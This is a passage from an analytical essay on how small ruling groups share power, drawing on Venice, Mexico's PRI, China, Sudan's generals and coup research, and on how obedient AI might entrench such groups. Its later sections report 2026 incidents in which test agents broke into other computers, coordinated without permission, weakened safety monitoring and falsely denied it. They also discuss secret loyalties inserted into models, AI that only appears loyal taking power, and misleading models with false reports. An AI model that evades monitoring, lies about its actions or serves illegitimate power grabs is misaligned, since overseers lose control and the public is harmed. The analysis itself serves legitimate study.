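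Oil money has helped the Gulf's ruling families keep their relatives happy. It can't be the whole explanation of why they lasted, because the kings of Iraq and Libya and the shah of Iran had oil too and were still overthrown. Foreign protection is harder to rule out. Iraq drove Kuwait's ruling family out of the country in 1990, and an American-led army put it back in power.

### How China's leaders lost their rules

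The Chinese leaders who outlived Mao had good reason to fear another Mao, since he had purged many of them. The constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. By 2002, the Communist Party's leaders had developed an unwritten rule that nobody aged 68 or over could begin a new term in the top leadership. Each member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, looked after a policy area, and the committee tried to decide important questions by consensus.

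Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002, and Hu handed it to Xi Jinping in 2012. That year, the publisher's description of a book by Svolik (2012) used contemporary China as an example of a dictatorship with regular, institutionalised changes of leader.

The rules were always weaker than this suggests. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and no comparable term limit applied to the party leader or the chairman of the military commission. Deng Xiaoping and other party elders forced out two party leaders in the 1980s, although Deng never held that post. In 1997, Jiang used an age limit of 70 to retire a rival, Qiao Shi, but stayed on himself at 71. He also kept the military chairmanship for two years after giving up the party leadership. Only the handover to Xi was both complete and on time.

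Xi then removed the restraints one after another. Retired members of the Standing Committee had been safe from prosecution, but in 2015 a court sentenced one of them, Zhou Yongkang, to life in prison for corruption. The party congress of 2017 didn't promote an obvious successor. In March 2018, the national legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to two. In October 2022, Xi began a third term as party leader at 69. General Zhang Youxia stayed in the Politburo at 72, while the prime minister, Li Keqiang, had to leave at 67. Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe China as having eliminated the restrictions on its top leader's power.

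This is roughly what Boix and Svolik's theory predicts when the balance of power shifts. The age limit held while several leaders, and the retired elders behind them, had followings in the party and the army. By 2018, Xi had replaced many senior officials and officers, so colleagues who disliked the change had little to threaten him with. Outsiders can't tell how many disliked it. The old rules did not protect the generals he purged in 2025 and 2026.

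### Regimes born in revolution

Some of the most violent dictatorships lasted a long time for reasons other than term limits and councils. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way examine regimes that took power in a violent revolution and then tried to transform society. They report that 71% of these regimes survived at least 30 years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. The comparison covers the period since 1900 and includes only about 20 revolutionary regimes.

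Their explanation starts with the revolutionaries' extremism. When a new government seizes land, attacks the church or threatens its neighbours, its enemies fight back, often leading to civil war or invasion. Some revolutionaries lose, but those who win form a cohesive elite that has learned to treat any split as treason. They have also built their own army, and its commanders usually belong to the same movement. The war has destroyed many landowners, rival parties and other independent centres of power, so a discontented insider has few people to turn to.

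An elite can be cohesive in this sense and still kill its own members. Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China are both on the list. Their leaders killed or imprisoned many old comrades, but the victims' friends didn't split the party or lead the army against it. Levitsky and Way expect this loyalty to weaken as the founding generation dies.

The 71% includes regimes that failed quickly as well as famous survivors. Hungary's revolutionary government of 1919 lasted 133 days, and the Khmer Rouge governed Cambodia for less than four years. But a movement that can win a civil war may have been unusually united before it began, in which case some of the unity attributed to the war already existed.

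Mexico and China also count as revolutionary regimes. The PRI and the Chinese Communist Party may therefore have lasted partly because of how they won power, and less because of their rules about giving up office.

### What the survivors have in common

The groups that relied on sharing or rotating power went about it in very different ways, but they had some features in common.

| Group | Who had a stake in it | What losers could usually expect | Serious foreign enemy |
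|---|---|---|---|
| Venice's nobles | Hundreds of nobles, later more than 2,000 | Another election within a few years | Often |
| The PRI | Politicians and officials across Mexico | A chance of office under the next president | No |
| Brazil's generals | The officer corps | Retirement with a pension | No |
| The Gulf families | Large families of princes | Money, and perhaps another post | At times |
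| China's leaders, 1992 to 2012 | Senior party officials | A comfortable retirement | No immediate threat |

In all five, many more people had a stake in the system than held top positions, and a person who lost a contest could usually keep his life and his income. Most also had much to lose in a civil war, such as the Venetians' trade or the princes' oil money. A foreign enemy may have helped Venice and the revolutionary regimes, but Mexico and Brazil lasted without one. Clear public rules weren't essential either, since the Gulf families had few.

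This list can easily mislead, because people remember these groups for having lasted. If 200 ruling groups each had a 10% chance of collapsing every year, about eight would survive 30 years by luck alone. Most of the eight would have had a council or some rule about succession, and historians would probably credit it for their survival. A fair test also has to count the groups that had the same arrangements and failed.

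Genoa, another trading republic, tried voting rules as elaborate as Venice's. In 1528, its nobles organised themselves into 28 groups with equal representation and filled offices through rounds of nominations, votes and lotteries. Molinari (2023) simulated these rounds in *Much ado about nothing* and found the system so biased that it could not have brought the nobles together. They fought a short civil war in 1575. But the republic survived its bad rules, revising them the next year and lasting until 1797.

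Single parties have a mixed record too. After independence, Tanzania and Guinea both had a founding president and one legal party. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, retired in 1985 in favor of a chosen successor, and his party is still in power. In Guinea, the army overthrew the ruling party about a week after the founder died. Nyerere's decision to step down during his lifetime may explain the difference, though two cases aren't enough to prove it.

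### Could three to twenty people copy them?

Some of the devices need more people than a small group has. Venice's election procedure takes at least 45, because the seventh stage produces a committee of that size. Ragusa, a small republic on the Adriatic coast, changed its head of state every month and, according to Merelo, didn't let him serve again for two years, which takes at least 25 people. Long terms don't work for a small group either, because if seven partners took turns as leader for six years each, the last would have to wait 36 years.

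A small group could still hold regular meetings, rotate the leadership every year, divide control of the armed forces and promise the losers a safe retirement, but it would have difficulty finding someone to enforce these arrangements. In Venice, 17 men (the Council of Ten, the doge and his six councillors) handled the republic's most sensitive business, but the larger Great Council chose the Ten and replaced them every year. Brazil's presidents also had a larger group behind them, the officer corps, and Argentina's three commanders had to ask 22 senior officers to break their deadlock over the presidency in 1978.

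Yugoslavia came closer to a small group governing by rotation. After its leader, Josip Broz Tito, died in 1980, the eight members of its presidency, one from each republic and province, took turns as chair for a year each. The schedule worked for a decade. In May 1991, Serbia and its allies blocked the Croatian member, Stjepan Mesić, from taking his turn. He became chair on July 1 after European governments applied pressure, but by then Croatia and Slovenia had declared independence and fighting had begun. The members had all known whose turn it was, but they disagreed about whether the country should continue in its existing form, and nobody above them could make them keep to the schedule.

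A few people who ruled through AI systems might not need an officer corps or a party. They would then have no larger body to settle their disputes, unless sharing control of the systems could settle them.

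## What infighting at the top means for everyone else

When a ruling group can't settle its own disputes, it sometimes falls sooner, or its members court the public to beat each other. The people it governs may gain from either, but a fight at the top can also end in a new dictatorship or a war.

### What replaces a fallen regime

Geddes and colleagues find that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought democracy. The regime often outlives its leader, and more than half of the regimes that fall are replaced by another autocracy.

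Democracy followed in fewer than one in five cases when coups, uprisings, rebels or foreign armies forced a regime out, but in nearly three-quarters of cases when a regime ended through an election or a rule change by insiders. This is discouraging for anyone who counts on infighting to bring democracy, because partners who turn on each other often use force. But force may not be the cause, since a country whose rulers are willing to negotiate may have been closer to democracy anyway.

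Only military regimes gave way to democracy more often than to another dictatorship. Personalist regimes gave way to democracy least often, and even between 1990 and 2010 only about half of those that fell became democracies.

A ruler who expects to lose the fight has some reason to prefer democracy, but a partner who expects to win has no such reason. Among the last leaders of autocracies, 60% avoided exile, prison and violent death when democracy followed, compared with 27% when another autocracy took over.

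### Whether coups help democracy

Both sides of this dispute can cite Niger. In February 2010, soldiers arrested President Mamadou Tandja, who had dissolved parliament and extended his own term. They held elections the next year, and a civilian took office. In July 2023, soldiers seized power again, little more than two years after the country's first peaceful handover between civilian presidents, as The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* recounts.

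Optimists, including Powell and Thyne, argue that a coup can remove a dictator who cannot be voted out. Sceptics reply that the usual result is another dictator. Between 1950 and 1989, 14% of successful coups against dictatorships led to democracy within two years, while 56% started a new dictatorship. From 1990 to 2015, the figures were 40% and 50%. Most of the other coups replaced the leader and left the regime in place.

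The two sides also disagree about which years to compare. If researchers compare years with and without a recent coup under the same regime, coups since 1990 have no clear link to democracy. The political scientist Michael Miller objected that this leaves out regimes so brief that they only had years with a recent coup, such as the junta that ran Niger in 2010. Comparing years within the same country includes those regimes, and coups are then positively linked to democracy. Under either method, coups are also associated with new dictatorships.

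In *Clouds with silver linings*, Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) offer a way to reconcile the two sides. A coup shows that the elite is divided, but they argue that a ruler has much more reason to offer reforms if he also faces mass protest. They tested this on changes between 1950 and 2019 in countries' Polity scores, which run from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). They count as mass protest any non-violent campaign of more than 1,000 people demanding a change of regime.

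Adding up their estimates for countries that weren't already democracies gives these changes in the year of the events, compared with a year with no coup or mass protest.

| | No mass protest | Mass protest |
|---|---|---|
| No coup | 0 | +1.1 |
| Failed coup | 0 | +2.3 |
| Successful coup | −1.0 | +1.7 |

A successful coup without protest makes a country less democratic, while a coup during mass protest is associated with a larger move towards democracy than protest alone. This may be partly because regimes that face both at once are weak. Only 13% of coups happen in the same calendar year as mass protest, and about 40% happen within a few years of it. The gains may not last. Dahl and Gleditsch cite Miller's finding that half of the transitions to democracy after coups fail within ten years.

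If a ruling group could use AI to prevent mass protest, its quarrels would fall in the table's less hopeful column.

Foreign governments can also influence what coup leaders do. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* (Thyne and Hitch, 2020) finds that coup leaders are more likely to move towards democracy if foreign democracies support them, and towards authoritarian rule if outsiders condemn them. But Egypt became a dictatorship after its army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, even though the United States avoided calling it a coup and continued its aid. *Electoral Reversals*, which covers more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001, finds that dependence on Western aid made competitive elections after a coup more likely, but only after the Cold War.

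Africa's recent record with coups is poor. Yekple and Mitkov (2026) count eleven on the continent between 2020 and 2025, often with crowds cheering in the streets. They argue that most Africans want generals to remove bad leaders and then leave, but that the generals often want to stay in power. *Understanding the Resurgence of Coups in West Africa* reports that military men now rule nine African countries.

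### Do transitions start with a split?

In 1986, the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter published an influential study of how dictatorships in southern Europe and Latin America had ended. They argued that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the regime, mainly between hardliners and softliners. Hardliners want to keep the dictatorship as it is. Softliners think it will eventually need some kind of electoral approval, so they loosen censorship or free prisoners to win allies outside the regime. People then use the new freedom to organise and demand more than the softliners meant to give.

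Rivalry among rulers can bring people some relief even when it doesn't lead to democracy. Within weeks of Stalin's death, his successors announced an amnesty that released more than a million prisoners. Beria proposed it, possibly to win support against his colleagues.

But O'Donnell and Schmitter started from countries where a transition had begun, so their work can't show how often a split leads to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 ruling groups split and 20 of the splits lead to democracy. Someone who studied only those 20 cases would find a split behind every transition, even though four out of five splits didn't lead to democracy. Stalin's and Mao's heirs split repeatedly without giving up one-party rule.

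Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle raised a different objection in the 1990s. They found that African transitions more often started with street protests. In their view, elites there were divided mainly over who got jobs and money, and politicians joined the protesters because they had lost out. If so, a split may result from public pressure rather than cause it.

*Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines all democratisations since 1800. It concludes that rulers' deliberate choices to share or surrender power, including choices made to outbid rivals or limit factional violence, can help explain at most about a third of them. In most of the others, rulers lost control through their own errors, as Argentina's junta did when it started a war and lost. Infighting may make such errors more likely, but people who depend on them for democracy also have to live through the consequences.

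### Fewer coups, more civil wars

A ruler can protect himself from a rival by expelling him from the government, along with others from the rival's ethnic group. Roessler (*The Enemy Within*, 2011) finds that in sub-Saharan Africa this lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war. An expelled rival loses whatever troops and contacts he had in the capital, so he can't easily stage a coup, but he can go home and start a rebellion.

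Roessler combined data on which ethnic groups held power with his own records of the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions. Rulers were more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years after being excluded, those allies and their ethnic group were 16 times more likely to rebel than when they shared power at the top.

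The practical effect depends on the original risk. If the risk had been 0.5% a year (an invented figure), it would rise to 8%, or about a 22% chance of rebellion over three years. The multiple may overstate the effect of the purge itself, because rulers have most reason to expel people who are already preparing to fight.

Exclusion also makes rebellions harder to stop. Bleck (2020) explains that when a government expels a group's leaders, it loses people who could warn it of trouble and calm things down. Her article, *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, reviews the later book in which Roessler tested the theory on 35 African countries.

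The war that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1998 is one of Roessler's main examples. Laurent Kabila had taken power the year before with Rwanda's help. He then ordered his Rwandan allies out of the country, and the resulting war drew in several neighbouring states.

Darfur, in western Sudan, is another example. Omar al-Bashir seized power in 1989 in alliance with the Islamist leader Hassan al-Turabi. Bashir and his ally Ali Osman Taha came to fear that Turabi's network would take over the government, and in 1999 they forced him out. The regime split along ethnic and regional lines and lost the intermediaries who had helped it contain an earlier rebellion in Darfur. When a new rebellion began in 2003, the government relied on militias known as the janjaweed, who killed civilians and burned villages across the region.

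### Sudan's two generals

Bashir later turned some of those militias into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The force gave Bashir a counterweight to the regular army. In April 2019, after months of mass protests, Hemedti and the army's generals removed Bashir. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan soon took charge of the army, and that summer he and Hemedti agreed to share power with civilians. Burhan chaired the ruling council, with Hemedti as his deputy.

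On October 25, 2021, the two generals seized full control and detained the civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok. Over the next year or so, the security forces killed more than a hundred people who protested against the coup.

Each general now had an army, and nobody above them could settle a dispute. This arrangement is unstable even in simple models of two-person coalitions. In December 2022 the generals signed a plan to return to civilian rule, which led to the crisis because it required the RSF to merge into the army. The army wanted the merger done in about two years, and Hemedti wanted ten. Once his men took orders from Burhan, Hemedti would have only promises to protect him. Burhan could expect a rival army in the capital until the merger was complete.

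Fighting broke out in Khartoum on April 15, 2023, less than 18 months after the coup. Each side accused the other of starting it.

The war has killed nearly 60,000 people, about 45 a day, and aid groups warn that the true toll could be much higher. Some 13 million people have fled their homes, and parts of the country have fallen into famine, according to ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026). The United States has accused the RSF of genocide in Darfur, which the RSF denies. By mid-2026, people in El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan, had endured 18 months of siege-like conditions, with drone strikes, severe water shortages and reports of summary executions, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Timeline April-June 2026* (2026).

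The army retook Khartoum in 2025 and is now advancing slowly towards Darfur, most of which the RSF still controls. The RSF is gaining some ground in the south-east, near Ethiopia, according to *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026). In October, Burhan ruled out negotiations and promised to fight until he defeats the RSF (allAfrica, *East Africa*, 2026).

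Infighting has now spread to the RSF. Senior commanders have been changing sides almost every week to take advantage of Burhan's amnesty, many bringing hundreds of fighters. One who left in October accused Hemedti of concentrating power among his relatives. In November, the RSF's director of counterintelligence, who comes from Hemedti's own tribe, defected too. These defections might shorten the war, but many Sudanese fear that commanders who join the army will escape punishment for their crimes.

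Burhan and Hemedti fell out soon after 2021, as a sceptic could have predicted then, and the war between them has killed hundreds of times as many people as the crackdown on protesters did while they ruled together.

### How much harm a short rule can do

Some ruling groups did most of their killing before any split could stop them. In Rwanda in 1994, an extremist government held power for about three months, during which its soldiers, militias and supporters killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. In Cambodia, between 1.5 and 2 million people, perhaps a fifth of the population, died in the Khmer Rouge's few years in power. Infighting helped to end the regime, but only after these deaths. Its leaders had purged their own commanders, and some who fled came back with the Vietnamese army that overthrew the regime in January 1979.

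Most of the disappearances in Argentina took place in the junta's first three years, when the commanders were already fighting over appointments. The worst of the killing was over by the time Galtieri pushed Viola out in 1981.

An argument among leaders can make a disaster worse. In the summer of 1959, the Chinese defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the countryside. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against anyone who shared his doubts. Frightened officials kept taking grain from starving villages, and the famine became much deadlier in 1960. Other leaders helped reverse the policy over the next two years, but by then tens of millions of people had probably died.

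Infighting that ends a group's rule early prevents more harm if the harm builds up steadily than if most of it comes at the start. Suppose a regime would do 100 units of harm over 40 years. If it did the same amount every year, infighting that ended it after eight years would prevent 80 units. But if it did 90 units in the first two years and spread the rest evenly over the other 38, the same infighting would prevent only about eight. Both figures are too high if the next government also does harm, and the successor is often another dictatorship.

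Some acts also keep doing harm after those responsible lose power. A group that lasted only a year could start a nuclear war or release an engineered disease, and later infighting would not undo the harm. To prevent such harm, infighting would have to stop the group before it acted, perhaps in its first weeks, when its members are least likely to fight.

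## What changes if AI does the work of lieutenants

Burhan and Hemedti could fight a war because tens of thousands of armed men obeyed them, and Hemedti grew weaker as his commanders changed sides. Rulers have always depended on people who might defect. Replacing those people with AI systems would remove one of the main reasons small ruling groups have been fragile, though it might also remove some of what held them together.

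### The case for a steadier group

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which soldiers and police restrain a government. If it treats them or their families too badly, they can overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. They can also refuse particular orders, as the Romanian army did in 1989. AI could weaken both restraints by automating much of the security forces' work, and better surveillance would help the government stop protests before they grew.

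Even now, refusals don't always stop an order. In 1973, two senior American officials left their posts rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him, but a third official then did it. A ruler with obedient AI systems wouldn't need to find an official willing to comply.

Forethought describes how a leader could acquire such systems without announcing a plan to seize power. In one scenario, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders. In another scenario, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that put his instructions first.

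If AI could do strikers' work, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. Eventually, the leader could use AI to replace even the allies who helped him take power. New rulers purge such allies more often than anyone else. Today, a ruler who does so has to appoint other people, who may betray him too, but obedient AI would end that cycle.

The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as planning and weapons design, and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. These AI workers would not be in short supply. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain.

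### From replaceable to unnecessary

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) connects this argument to selectorate theory. If loyal AI ran the army and the bureaucracy, a leader could stay in power with a much smaller coalition.

The simplified model of a leader and his supporters shows what might happen while AI is taking over the supporters' work. Suppose he needs ten people (W = 10) and nobody else could do their jobs (S = 10). He has to spend his whole budget to keep them. If AI becomes able to do the same jobs, it has the same effect as thousands of extra candidates. A supporter who defects can no longer count on the next ruler needing him, assuming the next ruler would control the same systems. The table uses the same patience as before, *d* = 0.9.

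| Stage | People needed (W) | Candidates, human or AI (S) | Share of budget the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can replace any of the ten | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| AI could do all ten jobs | 10 | 10,000 | 90% |
| AI does nine jobs, and many people could do the tenth | 1 | 10,000 | 90% |
| AI does nine jobs, and only one person can do the tenth | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| AI does all ten jobs | 0 | None needed | 100%, minus the cost of the AI |

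At the second stage, all ten people still have their jobs, but they have become much cheaper to keep loyal. Replacing nine of them then saves the leader no money, because a rival can offer the last one the whole budget instead of a tenth of it. If nobody else can do the last job, the leader is as badly off as he was at the start. In the model, one defection always brings him down, which is an exaggeration. Still, the result suggests that a leader who has automated almost everything may depend very heavily on the few people he still needs.

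The supporters can also foresee that AI might replace them. Selectorate theory assumes that their current leader has no reason to drop them. AI gives him one, since it may cost less than their loyalty and he needn't fear that it will try to take his job. Suppose they think there is an even chance each year that AI will replace them and leave them with nothing. Next year's income is then worth half as much to them, so *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Like the supporters of a dying ruler, they need more pay now to stay loyal. With 10,000 candidates, the leader's wage bill rises from 10% of the budget to 55%.

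A leader's power to replace his lieutenants makes them loyal, but they become disloyal if they expect him to use it soon. He could promise them generous pensions, but once AI was doing their work, nobody could make him pay.

Some partners might attempt a coup before automation weakens them. A general with a 40% chance of success this year but only a 10% chance after the drones arrive has good reason not to wait. In Sudduth's account of purges, partners accept losing power when they are already weak, but automation would often begin while they were still strong and could see it coming. They might also refuse to help build the systems, much as the weakest member of a trio refuses to help expel the strongest.

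But relying on this would be risky. Governments and armies would have many ordinary reasons to automate, such as saving money and keeping up with foreign rivals. A general might welcome drones in his own command without asking who would control them in five years. Even generals who saw the danger would have to find each other and agree on when to act, which is what makes coups hard today. A ruler could also wait for a war or other emergency, when a general who objected might look disloyal. Forethought expects military AI to get less scrutiny at such times.

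### Plots, able rivals and bad news

AI would make secret plots much harder even if people still held the important posts. In the earlier example, each approach to an officer carried a 5% risk of discovery, so plotters who approached ten officers had a 60% chance of staying secret. If AI monitoring raised that risk to 30%, their chance would fall below 3%, while plotters who approached only one officer would still have a 70% chance. Monitoring therefore does more to prevent a conspiracy of colonels than an agreement between two members of the ruling group, who already meet in private and may be able to exempt themselves from it.

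It could also frighten loyal people. Imagine that 20 of 10,000 officers are plotting, and that an AI system identifies 19 of them but also flags 1% of the innocent. It would flag about 119 officers, roughly 100 of them innocent. If the ruler arrested everyone on the list, the remaining officers would learn that loyalty didn't protect them, as the French deputies did under Robespierre. A ruler who still needed his officers would have to worry about that, but one with a fully automated army might not.

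AI looks most useful to a ruler who fears his most capable subordinates. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems don't build independent power bases, take bribes or defy authority out of personal conviction, as long as people succeed in controlling them. A ruler could then get excellent strategic advice without relying on someone who might try to replace him.

Bad information is a more complicated problem. Egorov and Sonin argue in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A repressive ruler has more to lose if he falls, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence. Better-informed subordinates then can't stop him from making a disastrous mistake.

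An AI adviser has no career or family to protect, so it could report that the army isn't ready or that the harvest has failed. But it might flatter the ruler if its developers had trained it to please him, and he might not believe an honest report anyway, just as Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of a German invasion in 1941. Automation could make this kind of mistake more harmful, because human officials sometimes delay or soften a foolish order, while machines built to obey would carry it out at once.

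### When the ruler dies

A ruler who needed no one's help would still be mortal. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control almost every part of life, could last indefinitely. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that the best-known examples were fairly short-lived. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years before losing the war, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died.

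Caplan thinks succession largely determines how long such rule lasts. The founder needs heirs as committed as he is. But as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may weaken their faith in the system. Caplan attributes the Soviet collapse to "half-hearted Communists" such as Mikhail Gorbachev. In a later post on Econlib (2010), he argues that Stalin would have murdered a few million people and kept power if he had been in Gorbachev's place.

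A ruthless leader needs people who will carry out ruthless orders. In June 1989, China's leaders sent the army against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, and their party still rules. Ceauşescu tried the same in Romania that December and fell because his army stopped obeying. AI soldiers might remove this limit on what a leader can do.

Caplan concludes that the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the greatest political danger is movement towards a world government, which would have no freer countries to compete with. He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, though he admits this involves a lot of guesswork (Econlib, 2008).

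Most regimes survive a dictator's natural death, so Caplan's argument better explains why regimes soften, as they did under Khrushchev and Deng, than why they fall.

AI might prevent heirs from abandoning a founder's aims. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) could make institutions permanent. People pass on their beliefs imperfectly, but computers can copy information exactly and compare copies to find errors. A ruler could train AI systems to pursue his aims, store copies in many places, and have later systems consult the originals when new questions came up. If these systems also had enough force to defeat any opponent, the study argues, they could pursue the same aims for millions of years or more.

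MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a simpler method, in which a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that no generation of officials would drift away from the founder's views. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill lists institutions enforced by such AI among developments he considers fairly likely within our lifetimes and that could have extremely long-lasting effects.

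An AI successor could also avoid the crown prince problem. The longer an heir expects to outlive the ruler, the more reason he has to wait rather than seize power, so an AI system that could run indefinitely would do better to wait even if a coup were very likely to succeed. That helps the ruler only if the system shares his aims, because a system with different aims could wait just as long.

If medicine greatly extended a ruler's life, he might face more plots than an ordinary ruler, provided he still needed human partners. An heir who would die before the ruler would gain nothing by waiting, so even a small chance of a successful coup would be better than none. Caplan, however, counts longer lives for rulers among the things that could make totalitarian rule last, as 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains.

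Handing power to AI after a death also suits a single ruler better than a group. Partners who disagreed about the country's future as much as Argentina's officers did would have to decide whose aims the AI should preserve, and a bad choice might be irreversible. The succession fight could then begin while the founder was still alive, as people wrote the AI's instructions. Partners who hoped to inherit power would have good reason to prevent the handover.

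### Engineers as the new lieutenants

AI systems need people to train them, repair the data centres they run on, and protect them from hackers. Until AI can do all of this work, the people who do it could refuse or rebel much as officers can. There might be far fewer of them than officers, and their skills could be much harder to replace than a colonel's. A chief engineer might be in the position shown in the table's fourth row, where one irreplaceable person can demand everything.

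Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces to protect himself from the army, but their commander later helped to overthrow him. A ruler who used engineers to free himself from his generals could likewise end up depending on the engineers. He might not recognise the danger, because few politicians could tell a routine update from one that gave an AI system a secret loyalty.

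Unlike lieutenants, engineers don't command troops. They usually work for companies or ministries that can lock them out of the building, and a threat to their families might be enough to keep them working. But an engineer who controlled a force of armed robots could have the power of a general.

This dependence could also be brief. AI companies already have strong reasons to automate their research, and Forethought expects a company's leaders could eventually replace most of their technical staff with AI. The engineers would then face the same choice as the generals, though they would probably understand sooner what was happening.

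### Would the systems obey?

The case for a steadier group depends on AI doing what the ruler wants. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that it would. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of agents had coordinated with each other without permission, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents had then falsely denied having done so.

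None of these agents seems to have been trying to take power. METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and OpenAI said those in the October cases might simply have been too persistent. But a ruler who relied on AI for protection would need his systems to stay within their orders and report accurately what they had done. OpenAI had trouble ensuring this even though it had built the systems and had experts on staff. A dictator who had just replaced his experts with loyalists, or with more AI, might do worse.

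A ruler might accept some unreliability in machines, since human soldiers disobey too, but copies of the same AI model could all fail together, which is a more serious problem. Suppose that each of ten army units has a 10% chance of turning on the ruler. If the units decide separately, the chance that all ten turn on him is one in ten billion. If they all run on the same model with the same hidden flaw, the chance could be as high as 10%. Real soldiers influence each other, so the risk from a human army is far higher than one in ten billion, but a ruler can at least try to reduce it by keeping his commanders apart.

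He could buy systems from several developers to reduce this risk, but he would then depend on more companies and more engineers. Close supervision might not work either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee it. Forethought adds that someone might carry out a successful coup with AI systems that only appeared loyal, and then lose power to them.

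Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that autonomous AI will escape the control of authoritarian governments as well as democratic ones. Veitch relies mainly on legal theory and comparisons, such as an autocrat's inability to keep pollution from crossing a border. The disclosures from 2026 are better evidence that control is difficult, though they don't show that it's impossible for a determined government. If AI did escape a ruling group's control, its rule might be short, but the public wouldn't necessarily regain power.

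### AI that refuses

Developers could also deliberately design AI to disobey some orders. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how the company wants them to behave, tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The reasoning is close to Kulveit and colleagues' account of security forces. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and AI could remove that check unless AI itself sometimes refuses.

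Forethought recommends similar rules for all advanced AI. It expects pressure to make AI systems follow laws and ethical norms, especially in government and the armed forces, so it doesn't expect them to be blindly loyal to leaders by default. If developers succeeded in making AI systems follow these rules, thousands of them might refuse to help a plotter at once, and he couldn't win them over with bribes or threats to their families, as he might with human lieutenants.

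But a model can refuse to help with a power grab only if it recognises it as one. Forethought points out that AI systems often have less information about their situation than people do, so someone could mislead them with false reports about recent events. Many power grabs also look legal. A president who holds a referendum to abolish term limits might ask AI to draft speeches and analyse court rulings, and each request would look much like ordinary politics. A developer could watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations, but a leader who controlled the developer could stop the monitoring.

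He could also have engineers retrain the model or replace it with one that never had such rules. Retraining takes time and skilled help, and anyone who helps might expose the plan. A group that already controlled the state could do the work openly, so refusal is likely to work better against people trying to take power than against people who already hold it.

### Partial and full automation

Under partial automation, AI does much of the work of government and war, but some people outside the ruling group could still stop that work by refusing to cooperate. Under full automation, nobody outside the group could.

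Partial automation might be enough to seize power. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, as long as other forces stayed out of the fight. A small group with enough armed drones to hold the capital might do the same. It might then still need thousands of people to collect taxes, keep power stations running and control the rest of the country. Many of them would expect the group to replace them as soon as it could. The period between the seizure and full automation could therefore be more dangerous for the group than the early years of an ordinary dictatorship, although rapid progress in AI might make it short.

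Governments could keep people in positions where they can refuse orders. Forethought suggests leaving lower-ranking human officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general could use a large force only with their cooperation. A ruler would have an incentive to remove this check, and a country at war might too, because waiting for human approval slows its forces in a fast-moving battle.

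Full automation would largely end the danger from lieutenants if the systems obeyed. One person with sole control would have no human partners to fear. Two or more rulers would still have to fear each other, and they would have lost some of the people who used to restrain them. Under Argentina's junta, senior officers could break a deadlock between the commanders. Videla also couldn't be sure that his own corps commanders would fight the navy, whereas obedient AI systems would fight if ordered to.

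Fighting might also harm the partners less if machines did most of it. In the game of the two generals, if a fight lowers each general's payoff by 20, a surprise attack that succeeds 60% of the time tempts a general only when he thinks his partner is more likely than not to strike. If automation cut that loss to 10, the slightest suspicion that his partner might strike would be enough to tempt him.

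## Who controls the AI systems when several people share power

Even perfectly obedient AI systems need someone to give them orders. A single ruler could give all the orders himself, but three partners would have to agree on who gives them. AI might therefore change what the partners fight over without ending the conflict. Instead of competing for the loyalty of colonels and police chiefs, they would compete for *custody* of the AI systems, which means practical control over who can run them, change them, give them orders or switch them off.

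### The parts of custody

An AI model consists mainly of its *weights*, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. To use the model, a person needs the weights, computers to run it on, and permission to give it instructions. Different people usually control these three things.

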